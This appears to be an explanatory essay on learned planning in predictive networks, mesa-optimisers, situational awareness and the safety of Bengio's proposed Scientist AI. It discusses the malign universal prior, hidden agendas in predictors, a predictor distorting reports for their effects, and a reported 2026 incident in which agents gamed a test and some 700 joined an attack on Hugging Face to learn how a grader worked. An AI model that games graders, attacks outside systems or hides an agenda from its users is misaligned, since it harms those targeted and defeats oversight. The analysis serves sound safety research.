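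*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) applied inverse planning to puzzles where a player needs keys, some of them hidden in boxes, to reach one of four gems. After each move, the model estimates the cost of the best plan for every combination of gem and box contents, and puts these costs into the logit rule. Its inferences about the player's goal had a correlation of 0.93 with the judgements of human participants. The correlation was only 0.17 for a simpler model, which assumed that the player always moves closer to the gem it wants. That model can't account for a player who walks away from a gem to fetch a key.

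### Getting the values without planning

A predictor can store the values. Once somebody has solved the corridor, six numbers cover every choice the mouse can face. Records of past behaviour can supply values too. The predictor can learn from average journey times that the bridge takes 20 minutes and the tunnel 25, without planning a route. But stored values become wrong when somebody moves the cheese or closes the bridge, and they rarely cover a chess position after the opening, because a player rarely sees the same one twice.

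Heuristics can replace much of the search when the predictor only needs to recognise a goal. *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (Pereira, 2020) uses landmarks, which are states or actions that every successful plan must include. In some of the gem puzzles, only the circular gem requires a red key, so an observer who sees the player pick one up can infer the goal immediately. Pereira's methods check the player's progress through each goal's landmarks without running a planner during recognition. They were fast and accurate even when the description of the available actions was incomplete. Finding the landmarks still takes some computation, and landmarks don't determine the player's exact moves.

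Some predictions don't require action values. Predicting that the mouse will have the cheese within a minute requires only the mouse's goal and a rough idea of its ability, as with the forecasts from chess ratings.

Amortised prediction does the planning during training. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested this in chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds evaluating each legal move. This produced 15.3 billion action values, each an estimated chance of winning. Computing them one at a time would have taken about 24 years. They then trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to predict the value of a move in a given position. A short program plays chess by using the transformer to evaluate every legal move and picking the one with the highest value.

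The resulting player reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles, and only 1.3% of the starting positions were in its training data, so memorisation can't explain the result. But in a tournament between programs, the players that searched during the game were still much stronger:

| Network | Rating without search | Rating with search |
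|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 2470 |
| Leela | 2292 | 2858 |
| Transformer trained on Stockfish's values | 2299 | 2711 (Stockfish itself) |

By the Elo formula, Stockfish would score about 0.91 points per game against the transformer that imitates it. The transformer also had trouble finishing games it was winning. In one game, a smaller version had a checkmate in three moves and another in five, rated both as near-certain wins, and chose the slower one. Because the transformer has no record of its earlier moves, it could keep switching between winning plans without completing any of them. To prevent this, Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them looked winning, so the transformer's rating depends slightly on search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes a transformer built for playing strength that outperformed Ruoss and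 colleagues' model at a similar size and with less computation.

### What worst-case hardness rules out

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the problem's size. Most computer scientists believe no method can solve all such problems in polynomial time. As with Deep Blue, predicting a perfect player's every move is about as hard as playing perfectly. So probably no predictor can do it quickly on every level, whether it searches, uses stored values or runs a trained network.

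We can conclude little about typical predictions from this result. It concerns the hardest levels as boards grow without limit, and most levels on a small board may be far easier. It also concerns only the time a predictor needs, so it doesn't show that the predictor has to search. Most importantly, real players have limited time too. If a level is too hard for the player, the predictor has to forecast what a stuck player does, and knowing the solution doesn't help with that.

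A detailed model can therefore involve less optimisation than a coarse one. The courier's habits, for example, are easier to compute than the shortest route. Simulating a chess player who thinks five moves ahead does require a search, but it only needs to be as deep as the player's own.

### Look-ahead in a network that predicts a planner

Ruoss and colleagues gave their network no search procedure, but training can produce one. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for one in Leela's policy network, which takes a position and returns move probabilities in a single pass through 15 layers. The version they studied had learned from the results of tree searches by an earlier version of Leela, which makes it a good test of whether a network trained to predict a planner learns to plan.

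Jenner and colleagues used about 22,500 chess puzzles that the network solves but a weaker one doesn't. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it, and White gives checkmate with a rook on h4. If the network looks ahead, information on h4 should matter for its choice of the knight move. They tested this with activation patching. They made a small change to the board that affected the best move, then copied the network's activations on a single square from the altered board into its run on the original board.

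Patching the square where White's second move lands, such as h4, reduced the log-odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower its probability from 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the first move's own landing square, patching the most sensitive other square reduced the log-odds by only 0.55 on average. One component of the network carries information from the later move's square back to the first move's. Setting one number in this component to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, reduced the log-odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe identified the later move's landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in an untrained network.

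Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares different lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found evidence that it does, and that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though its look-ahead varies a lot between positions.

The look-ahead doesn't always determine the output. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read out the move the network would choose after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer had the winning move but the final output didn't. Most of these solutions sacrificed a piece, and the last layers usually replaced them with a quieter move. Look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles, and when the researchers steered the network away from caution, it solved 71.7% of them. The tree search used in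 training would have preferred the correct move in 99.4%. The network had therefore done enough planning to predict the tree search correctly, but then gave more weight to a preference for cautious moves that suits ordinary positions.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

Leela's network learned from a planner's results. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a Sokoban agent that learned from rewards over 250 million moves, with no planner to imitate and no built-in model of the game.

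Bush and colleagues trained probes on the agent's activations to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Together, these directions map the agent's intended route. The map grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before acting. In some levels, the agent first mapped a route that was blocked and then replaced it with a longer one that worked.

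To test whether the map guides behaviour, they designed levels with a short route and a long one, then edited the activations so that the map showed the long route. Depending on the layer they edited, the agent walked the long way in 90% to 99% of attempts and pushed a box the long way in 56% to 81%. Edits based on untrained probes succeeded in at most 34% of attempts.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. Some parts of its memory store the planned direction of movement for each square. Learned weights extend a path step by step, and when the path reaches an obstacle, they send a negative signal back along it that erases the dead end. When the researchers removed what these parts had stored from earlier steps, the solve rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did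 the same to the other parts. The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but strengthening the path-extending weights by a factor of 1.4 let it solve a 40-by-40 level.

### Planning a rhyme

Planning can also help a language model predict a poem, because the poet probably chose the rhyme before writing the rest of the line. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes an earlier finding about Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model followed a line ending in "grab it" with one ending in "rabbit", and an internal feature for "rabbit" controlled both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

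Hanna and Ameisen count a model as planning only if an internal representation causes it to produce a later word and also shapes the words before that one. They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to anticipate "accountant" to choose "an" over "a". Only the largest did this reliably. Switching off its features for the planned word made it worse at choosing "an", and amplifying such features in smaller models made them better. In couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance but seldom adapted the rest of the line to it.

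Results from other open models are mixed. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports that changing the activations at the end of a couplet's first line can redirect the rhyme even in the smallest models tested. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) found that probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they studied. But replacing the activations there redirected the rhyme only in Gemma-3-27B, in up to 63% of attempts. The other two models kept using the rhyming word in the first line and made almost no use of the rhyme information at the line break. A successful probe is therefore weak evidence of planning on its own, and the interventions in the chess and Sokoban studies are stronger evidence than the probes.

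### Mesa-optimisers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or similar for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap isn't an optimiser. Its designer searched for a way to keep water in the bottle, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. Training is an optimiser, since it searches for good network weights. If the trained network is also an optimiser, Hubinger and colleagues call it a mesa-optimiser, and they call the objective it uses to choose its outputs its mesa-objective.

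They also offer a simple model of when training should produce one. Training has a budget of P bits of optimisation, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates, and has to prepare the network for N different situations. It can spend the whole budget on tuned responses, or spend f(x) of it on building a search that adds x bits in whatever situation comes up. Each situation then gets

(P − f(x)) / N + x

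Suppose a model has 1,000 bits to divide evenly among its responses to different situations. It can instead use 200 of them to build a search that adds 10 bits to every response, and divide the remaining 800. With 10 situations, tuning alone gives 100 bits per response and the search gives 90, so tuning is better. With 100 situations, tuning gives 10 and the search gives 18, so the search is better. This fits the finding that networks learned to look ahead in chess and Sokoban, where nearly every position is new. A penalty on running time favours tuned responses.

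In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought mesa-optimisers would appear mainly in more advanced systems than those of the time. Taufeeque and colleagues say their Sokoban network is a mesa-optimiser whose objective differs slightly from its training reward. Training penalised the agent 0.1 for every step, but the network doesn't store the lengths of its paths. It takes whichever path connects to the target first. This is usually the shortest path, though the researchers could make the network choose the longer of two.

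### Whose search is it?

A search inside a network can look for good actions for an agent the network represents, or it can select the network's own outputs. In the corridor, a predictor runs value iteration over the mouse's steps, using the mouse's goal, and reports 88%. The search finds a good step for the mouse, but it doesn't select 88% from among possible reports. If we tell the predictor that the mouse is clumsy, with β = 0.1, the same search leads it to report 55%. If we tell the predictor that the mouse avoids cheese, it predicts a step to the left.

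A predictor that used a search to select its own outputs would compare possible reports by their consequences. Suppose its estimate is 88%, and an experimenter will take the cheese away if the report is above 80%, but only after the mouse has decided. A predictor that selected reports to get the mouse fed would report 79%, while an honest one would still report 88%.

The honest predictor only partly fits the definition of a mesa-optimiser. It does search for plans that score well on an objective represented inside it, namely getting cheese. But it doesn't choose its own outputs by whether they get cheese, so getting cheese isn't its mesa-objective. A network can contain a lot of search and still have no objective of its own in this sense.

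The distinction is harder to apply when the same circuits can do both jobs. The transformer trained on Stockfish's values is a predictor, but adding one line of code that picks the move with the highest value makes it a grandmaster-level player. Its weights and the computation in each pass stay the same. The two cases still differ in whose goal the search is given, whose actions it compares, and how the rest of the system uses the result, so examining the search circuit alone can't show which case it is.

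Sharing also shortens the step from predictor to agent. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a system able to reason about optimisers, including people, can probably reuse the same machinery to optimise. Suppose a planner takes 10,000 bits to describe, and a goal of the system's own plus a connection to its own outputs takes 200. A predictor that already uses a planner to model people would need only 200 more bits to become an agent, instead of 10,200. A simplicity prior would still penalise the agent heavily for those 200 bits. Bengio and colleagues also want training to give the connection to outputs no advantage, by never rewarding an answer for its effects.

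When a system acts on its own predictions, it makes little practical difference whether the goal belongs to the system or to the agent it predicts. A language model that plans the word "rabbit" on behalf of an imagined poet then writes the line itself, and a model that predicts a burglar's next command and then executes it has carried out the burglar's plan. The distinction does affect what the model will do when asked to predict someone else, but the burglary does the same harm either way.

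That difference suggests an experiment. The chess and Sokoban networks each had only one goal, winning or filling the targets, so the studies can't show whether the search would have worked equally well for another goal. Researchers could train one network to predict both players who want to win and players who are trying to lose, then check for the look-ahead circuits. If the search takes the player's goal as an input and follows it in both cases, the network is using the search to model the player rather than to pursue a goal of its own. If the predictions for losing players drift towards winning moves, the network may have its own goal, although the tendencies that Sandmann and colleagues found in Leela could cause the same drift.

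## Does a more detailed agent model know more about its own situation?

A Predictor uses a burglar's beliefs as well as his goal to work out what he will do. Suppose he knows that a Predictor is simulating him and that the police will read its forecast. His best plan might then be to behave innocently for as long as the simulation lasts, which would make the forecast wrong. AI researchers use the term "situational awareness" for an agent's knowledge of what it is and what situation it is in, including whether somebody may be simulating it.

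A detailed simulation may seem more likely to have such knowledge than a goal and a value of β. But the detail of a model and the knowledge it gives the agent can vary separately:

| Modelled agent | Detail of its thinking | What it knows about its situation |
|---|---|---|
| A chess player who wants to win | Low | The position and the rules |
| An ideal reasoner that shares all the world model's beliefs | Low | Everything in the world model, including what Predictors are and who uses them |
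| A medieval farmer, simulated neuron by neuron | Very high | His village, his trade and his religion |
| An AI researcher, simulated neuron by neuron | Very high | How Predictors work, and that one might be simulating her |

Like Bob's model of Alice, the theory of the ideal reasoner can be short because it uses beliefs the world model already contains. If the world model includes a company that simulates its rivals' executives, an ideal reasoner in the role of one of those executives can estimate how likely it is to be in such a simulation. The farmer can't, even if simulating him takes a billion times more computing, because he has never heard of a computer. The coarse model of the ideal reasoner therefore represents its own situation better than the detailed model of the farmer does.

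Describing what an agent doesn't know can make a theory longer. "Her beliefs match the world model" is a short phrase, while a list of everything the commuter doesn't know could be very long. A simplicity prior may therefore favour coarse models in which the agent knows too much, until the data show otherwise. The data soon show that she doesn't know the umbrella is in the cupboard, because she looks for it by the door, but few records would show whether she knows about the Predictor.

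### What acting on it requires

An agent can act on being in a simulation only if it has a concept of simulation, evidence about where it is, time to reason, and an output that affects the real world. Extra detail mainly adds time to reason, because a cognitive simulation works through one thought after another. The simulated researcher has a few minutes to think if the simulation covers her choosing lunch, and much longer if it covers a year of work on a problem. An ideal reasoner has by definition drawn every conclusion, but the Predictor still has to compute them and will miss some.

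A more detailed model of a person includes the concept of simulation only if that person has it. Detail also doesn't give a simulated researcher evidence that she is in a simulation, because an accurate simulation gives her exactly the evidence that the real researcher has. If both suspect that they are in a simulation and act on the suspicion, the forecast of the real researcher's behavior is still correct. They behave differently only if the simulated researcher notices something that the real one doesn't, such as a street that is blank wherever she isn't looking. Adding detail to her surroundings removes such clues.

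The agent's effect on the real world depends on how people use the forecast and on the posterior of the theory that contains the agent. If that theory changes its prediction from 20% to 90%, the Predictor's average rises by 0.7 percentage points when the theory's posterior is 1%, and by 42 points when it is 60%.

### Christiano's argument about the universal prior

In 2016, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that all four conditions could hold inside Solomonoff's prior (also called the universal prior). *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a situation where this would matter. A person in a sealed room will think about a question for a year and then feed the answer into a predictor as a string of bits. The predictor's users want to know the answer now and plan to act on it.

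One program that predicts the answer simulates our universe and reads off what the person types. Another simulates a simpler universe, where a civilisation evolves. Its members work out their physics and realise that a short program could be computing their universe, in which case events there contribute to the universal prior. They guess which events such a program would be most likely to output. Then they simulate other universes, including ours, and look for people using the universal prior to make important decisions. They copy those people's data into the places they expect the program to read. The program therefore predicts our data correctly and gains posterior probability. At a time they choose, they write something else, such as an answer that persuades the predictor's users to run code that serves the civilisation's goals.

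In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Xu (2020) estimated how short such a program could be. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, takes 6 bytes to write in the most favourable language. A starting pattern that leads to intelligent life might take another 8 bytes, and a rule for reading the output another 2, for a total of 16. Xu considered any estimate from 10 to 1,000 bytes reasonable.

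The honest program also needs bits to specify where in our universe the data come from. The civilisation saves some of these bits by ignoring everyone it has no reason to influence. Xu guessed that between one in a million and one in a billion universes use a version of the prior that favours the civilisation, and that one decision in 1,000 is important. By these estimates, concentrating on those cases would save 30 to 40 bits.

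The argument assumes an extremely detailed simulation so that a civilisation can evolve in it, but none of the detail describes the person in the sealed room. The argument also assumes enough computing to run a universe that simulates other universes, and a civilisation that understands the universal prior and knows who uses it. Farmers in the same universe, simulated in just as much detail, would have no influence over the prediction.

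### Objections and replies

Xu argued that a program can predict well and later start to mislead without needing extra bits for the switch, because the program contains only the physics and its inhabitants think of the switch themselves.

Michael Cohen, a co-author of both Scientist AI papers, debated the argument with Christiano in *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*. Cohen objected that the civilisation has almost no evidence about which events the program outputs, or whether a given signal becomes a 0 or a 1. Christiano answered that the civilisation would aim for one particular string: our data so far, followed by the bit it wants us to predict. If it guesses the encoding wrong, the output won't match our data and the program drops out of the posterior, so the only programs left are those for which it guessed right.

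Cohen then estimated how many bits each step takes and compared the total with that of a program that directly searches for data that matter to decision-makers. That program would save the same number of bits without a civilisation.

| Step | Estimated bits |
|---|---|
| A civilisation evolves | 18 |
| The program's output hasn't started yet | 18 |
| The civilisation guesses correctly what the program outputs | 40 |
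| It decides to imitate data that matter to decision-makers | 15 |
| It decides to mislead them later | 5 |
| **Total** | **96** |
| **Direct search, with no civilisation** | **30** |

After a further objection from Christiano, Cohen lowered the 40 to 25. The direct search still needs 51 fewer bits, which makes it about 2 × 10^15 times more probable. But Cohen gave wide ranges, which add up to as little as 47 bits for the civilisation and go as high as 100 for the direct search. Christiano thought the comparison was wrong in any case, because the civilisation could build whatever signal is easiest for a program to find, and that should be easier to specify than "data that matter to decision-makers". The last two steps together imply that only one civilisation in a million would try, which Christiano found surprisingly low. Christiano mainly doubted whether any advanced civilisation would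 want to do this.

The blogger nostalgebraist (2024), in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, pointed out that nobody inside a computable universe can compute the universal prior or simulate someone who uses it. The civilisation could simulate people who use a practical substitute, but that substitute would favour fast programs over slow ones, such as a program that runs a whole universe. A commenter replied that approximate knowledge may be enough. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess whom it will trust without building a copy of it.

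The objection about speed seems right for any system that people could build, including a Scientist AI, whose limited computing counts against theories that are hard to use. But a theory in ordinary language can assert in one sentence, without simulating a universe, that somebody is simulating our world and will intervene at an important moment. This coarse agent model predicts very little unless the Predictor also works out who the simulators are and what they want, so its influence depends on the Predictor's knowledge. Kosoy similarly argues in *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform* that an AI's risk from potential simulators depends on how much it knows about the civilisations that might exist. She suggests an "atheist prior" that excludes simulation hypotheses, but expects it might be very difficult to build.

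Wyeth (2025) had thought the argument simply wrong, but takes it more seriously in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*. The universal prior doesn't include the fact that its data reach a computer that people built to make predictions. Under the prior, the data could just as well come from the inside of a star, so the honest program needs extra bits to specify that they come from a decision-maker's sensors. The simulators' program needs almost no extra bits for this, because the simulators target only decision-makers. If Wyeth is right, the problem is worse when a predictor lacks information about what it is.

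Wyeth still guesses that the universal prior isn't dangerous in practice, partly because the simulation hypothesis loses probability whenever an important moment passes without interference. If it assigns a 10% chance of interference to each such moment, 20 uneventful ones reduce its odds against the honest hypothesis to 12% of what they were. Wei Dai, whom Wyeth quotes, argues that the simulators could avoid this by ending each simulation after they interfere and starting a new one that matches our history so far.

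### Competent agents encode their environment

The ideal reasoner knows about its environment because its modeller says so. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that an agent that is good at enough different tasks must encode such knowledge, however it was built. Their agent accepts goals that consist of up to n steps in sequence, and alternatives between such sequences. Its chance of achieving any of these goals is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. From its choices alone, an observer can then recover the probability P of any change in the environment, with an error of at most

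√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose a mouse slips on 25% of its attempts to move on the ice, and we let it choose between two bets on its next 100 attempts. If it starts by going left, it wins if it slips at most k times. If it starts by going right, it wins if it slips more than k times. A perfectly competent mouse goes right for every k up to 24 and left from 25 onwards. From where it switches, we can infer that it slips about a quarter of the time, without looking inside its head. For a mouse that achieves at least 90% of the best possible success rate, the formula limits the error in this estimate to 0.065 with goals of 101 steps and 0.020 with goals of 1,001 steps.

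Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All their agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee didn't apply, but the recovered models were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. The proof assumes that the agent never chooses at random and can observe the whole environment. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. An agent that randomises must still encode its environment, though the model an observer can recover is less accurate.

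Suppose a coarse model reproduces such an agent's choices for every goal. We could offer the coarse model the same bets and recover the same probabilities, so it must encode the environment too. It may be described only as "wants cheese and acts well", but its planner has to get the probabilities from the world model around it. Making an agent model coarser removes steps of thinking, but it can't remove this knowledge as long as the model stays equally competent at the same range of goals. Less competent models don't need it. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent whose goals all concern the next step need not encode its environment, even if it acts perfectly.

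The theorem covers only the environment where the agent is competent, which for a chess player is the board. An agent that can carry out long plans involving AI companies would have to encode how those companies behave, probably including what they do with predictions. Even that agent might not encode rare events. With 101 steps and δ = 0.1, the error for an event with a probability of one in 1,000 can be 0.0047, nearly five times the probability. An agent can also know how simulations work without knowing that it is in one. Richens and colleagues' agent always sees the full state of its environment, so their theorem doesn't address agents that are unsure where they are. They also caution that the agent's choices encode the model, which doesn't show that the agent uses it to plan.

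### What the Scientist AI may know about itself

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed several ways to keep a Scientist AI from developing situational awareness. Each query goes to a fresh instance with no memory of earlier queries, so the same question always gets the same answer. Queries should not refer to the AI itself. If that isn't possible, users can ask about a hypothetical world where the AI's answer has no effect, for instance because someone deletes it immediately.

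Without memory, an agent inside the Predictor can't collect evidence or continue a train of thought from one query to the next. But it still has whatever knowledge the world model gives it, and it doesn't need to remember a conclusion it would reach from every query. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged that a hidden agent could try to infer its situation from the question. For example, a request to estimate the harm from an AI agent's proposed software patch strongly suggests that the answer will determine whether the patch goes ahead.

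The hypothetical question supposes that nobody will read the agent's answer, so an agent that accepts this premise has nothing to gain from distorting the answer. In reality people do read it, and an ideal reasoner with access to the whole world model could know that people ask such questions to use the answers. The hypothetical must also be consistent with the data. If it contradicts them, the conditional probability is undefined and all answers are equally correct, so Bengio and colleagues want to reject such queries.

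Users will often need to know what happens if people read the answer. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of a run if nobody publishes a forecast, and publishing one adds half the forecast probability to that chance. A published forecast of 5% then makes the true probability 7.5%. The only forecast that stays correct after publication is 10%, because 5% plus half of 10% is 10%.

To handle such cases, the 2026 design by Bengio and colleagues represents the system's own released answers as variables in the world model. Users can ask what would happen if one of these variables were set to a given value. If releasing any one of several forecasts would make it come true, separate code selects one using criteria that people can inspect.

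A strong predictor would form hypotheses about itself anyway. Its data will include papers about the Scientist AI and news about LawZero, and later versions may train on records of what happened after earlier versions answered. The 2026 design allows for this and relies mainly on training that never rewards an answer for its effects. Statelessness is only an additional safeguard against strategies that need memory. If Wyeth is right about the universal prior, some self-knowledge may even help, because a Predictor that models its data as collected by people to make predictions doesn't need to posit simulators to explain why the data come from decision-makers' sensors.

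The Predictor's knowledge of its own situation could still end up in its models of people who lack that knowledge, since the shortest description of someone's beliefs may refer to the Predictor's own beliefs. Researchers could test for this by asking for the same forecast of the burglar's behavior twice, once with a note about who will read it. The burglar doesn't know about the note, so the two forecasts should match unless the reader's identity is itself evidence about him. If the forecast shows him as more law-abiding when the police will read it, the Predictor's model of him is using information he doesn't have.

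## Are coarse agent models safer?

A person can check the coarse model of the burglar by reading just three statements, about his goal, his beliefs and how careful he is. If the model also gave him a wish to mislead the police, the reader would probably notice it as a fourth statement. In a neuron-by-neuron simulation, the same wish might consist of thousands of unlabelled connection strengths.

The 2026 design for the Scientist AI is meant to keep agents readable in this way. Any statements the Predictor uses from the Explainer are in ordinary language, so Bengio and colleagues expect a theory about a scheming agent to appear where people can inspect it. They acknowledge that the network might also contain beliefs it can't express in words. A readable description of an agent's goal can also be wrong, because the same behaviour fits many goals.

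Coarse models also leave less computation for strategy. Predicting whether the commuter takes her umbrella requires one line of arithmetic, which is too little to contain a plan to deceive anyone. A simulation of an AI researcher's working year contains about 2,000 hours of reasoning, and two hours spent plotting against the Predictor's users would be only a thousandth of that.

### Simulated people who might matter morally

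A detailed simulation of a person might also be conscious. The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested the word "mindcrime" for cases where an AI's own thinking does moral harm. Arbital's *Mindcrime* gives the example of an AI that contains trillions of suffering conscious beings. This could happen by accident if the best way to predict people involves models detailed enough to be people.

Arbital compares this with models of an aeroplane. A rough model might include only the plane's shape, mass and engine power. A model that engineers can use has to simulate the air flowing over the wings, and as its predictions improve, its calculations may become more like a flight. Models of people could develop in the same way, but Maia-2's predictions of novices' blunders suggest that a model can become more accurate without its calculations becoming more like human thought. The moral risk therefore depends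 on how a model computes its predictions, and accuracy alone is a poor guide to it.

The number of simulations could be enormous. Suppose a Predictor answers a million questions a day about how people would behave in a fire, and runs 100 simulations for each. That makes 100 million simulated people a day in a situation nobody would deliberately put a real person in. Even if each had a one-in-a-million chance of being conscious, we would expect 100 conscious ones a day.

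In *Nonperson Predicates* (2008), Yudkowsky proposed testing models before running them. A nonperson predicate is a test that returns 0 only if a model is definitely not a person. It may return 1 for many harmless models, but the AI can use several tests, and a single 0 is enough to approve a model. Yudkowsky hoped that quick tests would approve nearly everything an AI needs. The logit rule with a goal and a few beliefs would pass a very simple test, such as a limit of 1,000 computing steps. Detailed models are much harder to approve, because we would need to know what makes a mind conscious.

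Yudkowsky wanted to bar a Bayesian AI from considering theories that are themselves people. Excluding them could make the AI less accurate if no simpler theory predicts people as well. A milder rule would let the AI keep such theories in its posterior but forbid it to run them, since a theory that nobody runs can't suffer. The AI would then have to estimate what a simulation would predict without running it. Amortised prediction doesn't fully solve this problem, because the network may have learned from examples produced by running simulations.

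*AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) argues that acceptable AI development has to avoid both building unaligned systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration. Coarse models clearly help avoid mistreatment, but their effect on the threat to humanity is more mixed.

### Predicting a perfectly rational burglar

As β grows in the logit rule, the modelled agent approaches a maximiser, which always picks the best option for its goal. Suppose real burglars know three ways into a certain kind of house, and the Predictor has enough information about alarm systems to find a fourth, which nearly always succeeds. An accurate simulation of a burglar would have him try one of the three known ways, such as the back window. But if a coarse model has a high β and access to all the Predictor's information, its burglar will use the fourth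 method, and anyone who reads the forecast will learn it.

The harm this forecast can do depends on how well the Predictor plans, and very little on how clever real burglars are. A Predictor that couldn't find the fourth method would reveal nothing new. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues recognised a similar danger in asking a Scientist AI for action plans. Sampling the most probable plans might amount to maximising a reward, and a search for plans that meet both a demanding goal and a safety rule might find loopholes in the rule.

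An accurate simulation, like that of the LSD chemist, can reveal only plans that the simulated person would think of.

### Accidents among people who rarely make mistakes

Coarse models can also make the world look safer than it is. Suppose a chemical plant carries out 10,000 safety checks a year, and an accident happens if both the operator and the supervisor skip the same check. A coarse model gives each of them a 1 in 1,000 chance of skipping a check, when the true chance is 1 in 100. If their lapses are independent, the model underestimates the chance that both skip a given check by a factor of 100. Its estimate of the chance of an accident is about 1% a year, but the true chance is about 63%.

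Under the logit rule, this error is largest when the stakes are highest. If β = 1 and skipping a check lowers the operator's utility by 7 units, the rule predicts that she skips it about once in 1,100 times. For a check where the loss is 14 units, it predicts about once in 1.2 million. A tired operator, like the commuter in a hurry, may forget the two checks equally often.

Mistaken beliefs matter as much as lapses. *AI Safety* describes a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents found a shortcut to the answers in a cybersecurity test. An automated grader checked only the answers, but the agents believed it would also examine their activity records and reject answers obtained through the shortcut. About 700 of them therefore took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the grader worked. A coarse model that gave the agents a goal and true beliefs about the grader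 would have given them no reason to attack.

Using a language model to stand in for people could introduce the same bias. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that language models choose consistently and rationally in psychological decision tasks, and don't decide the way people do. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) found that groups of language models cooperate more than people do and differ less from one another. Both papers tested the models' own behavior, but a model can predict human mistakes that it wouldn't make, as Centaur did after training on human choices.

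Assuming that agents are more rational than they are can make a forecast too cautious or too optimistic, depending on the agent. A guardrail that overestimates an attacker's skill will block too much, which is usually the safer mistake. The forecast becomes dangerously optimistic when it overestimates the people who are supposed to notice an attack, follow instructions or shut something down in time.

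### The price of a hidden agenda

The posterior might also include theories that explain the data well but contain an agent with a hidden agenda, as in Christiano's argument about the universal prior. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues gave two reasons to expect such theories to have little weight. First, adding an agent with an agenda takes extra bits. Ten extra bits cut a theory's prior by a factor of 1,024, and an elaborate agenda would probably take many more. Second, the network never has enough computing power, so using some to plan a long-term takeover would make its predictions less accurate elsewhere. They call the combination of a lower prior and worse predictions a "double penalty".

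One objection is that theories of human data already contain many agents. An honest theory of the medical literature has to include companies that want to sell drugs, so an agenda can reuse the goals and planning already there. Suppose the honest theory is that a company reports its results truthfully, and a rival theory adds "except for one particular drug". The exception might take only 20 bits to describe, but that still makes the rival about a million times less probable. Reusing existing agents therefore reduces the penalty but doesn't remove it.

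The penalty gives less protection against agendas in general than against any one of them. There are about a million 20-bit exceptions, and together they could have as much prior probability as the honest theory. Many would pull the forecast in different directions and partly cancel out. Evidence of a real agenda, such as independent trials that contradict the company's reports, should also overcome the penalty. The dangerous agendas match all the data so far and make a difference only later.

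The bits an agenda adds carry the same complexity penalty whether the honest theory takes 200 bits or a million. But a detailed simulation can reduce the number of bits the agenda needs if the simulated person already has some of the necessary knowledge and motives. A coarse model of an ideal reasoner also reduces that number, because it can use everything in the world model. Coarse models have a clearer advantage in inspection, since 20 suspicious bits are much easier to find among 200 than among a million.

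The computing half of the penalty faces a different objection. In a discussion of *some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, a reader pointed out that people normally build predictors by fitting a model to past observations, which doesn't involve putting a scheming agent in a box. The reply was that the best-fitting model may itself be a consequentialist, a system that chooses outputs for their effects, because such systems are more general than collections of heuristics. If so, planning could improve the predictions enough to justify its computing time. But predicting well requires working out what the people in the data would plan, and planning a takeover adds computation without improving the predictions. The added computation is large compared with what an umbrella forecast needs, but tiny compared with what it takes to simulate a year of research.

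### Malicious agents in an honest posterior

The 2026 paper puts less emphasis on excluding such agents. Bengio and colleagues argue that if the data support a theory about a malicious agent, the posterior should include that theory, and its estimates of harm should rise as a result. For example, a guardrail might evaluate a software patch whose author may have planted a back door. If the patch contains a back door, installing it has a 60% chance of causing harm. Otherwise the chance of harm is 0.1%, the same as if nobody installs the patch.

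| Probability of a back door | Probability of harm | Rise in log-odds over doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0 |
| 0.5% | 0.40% | 1.4 |
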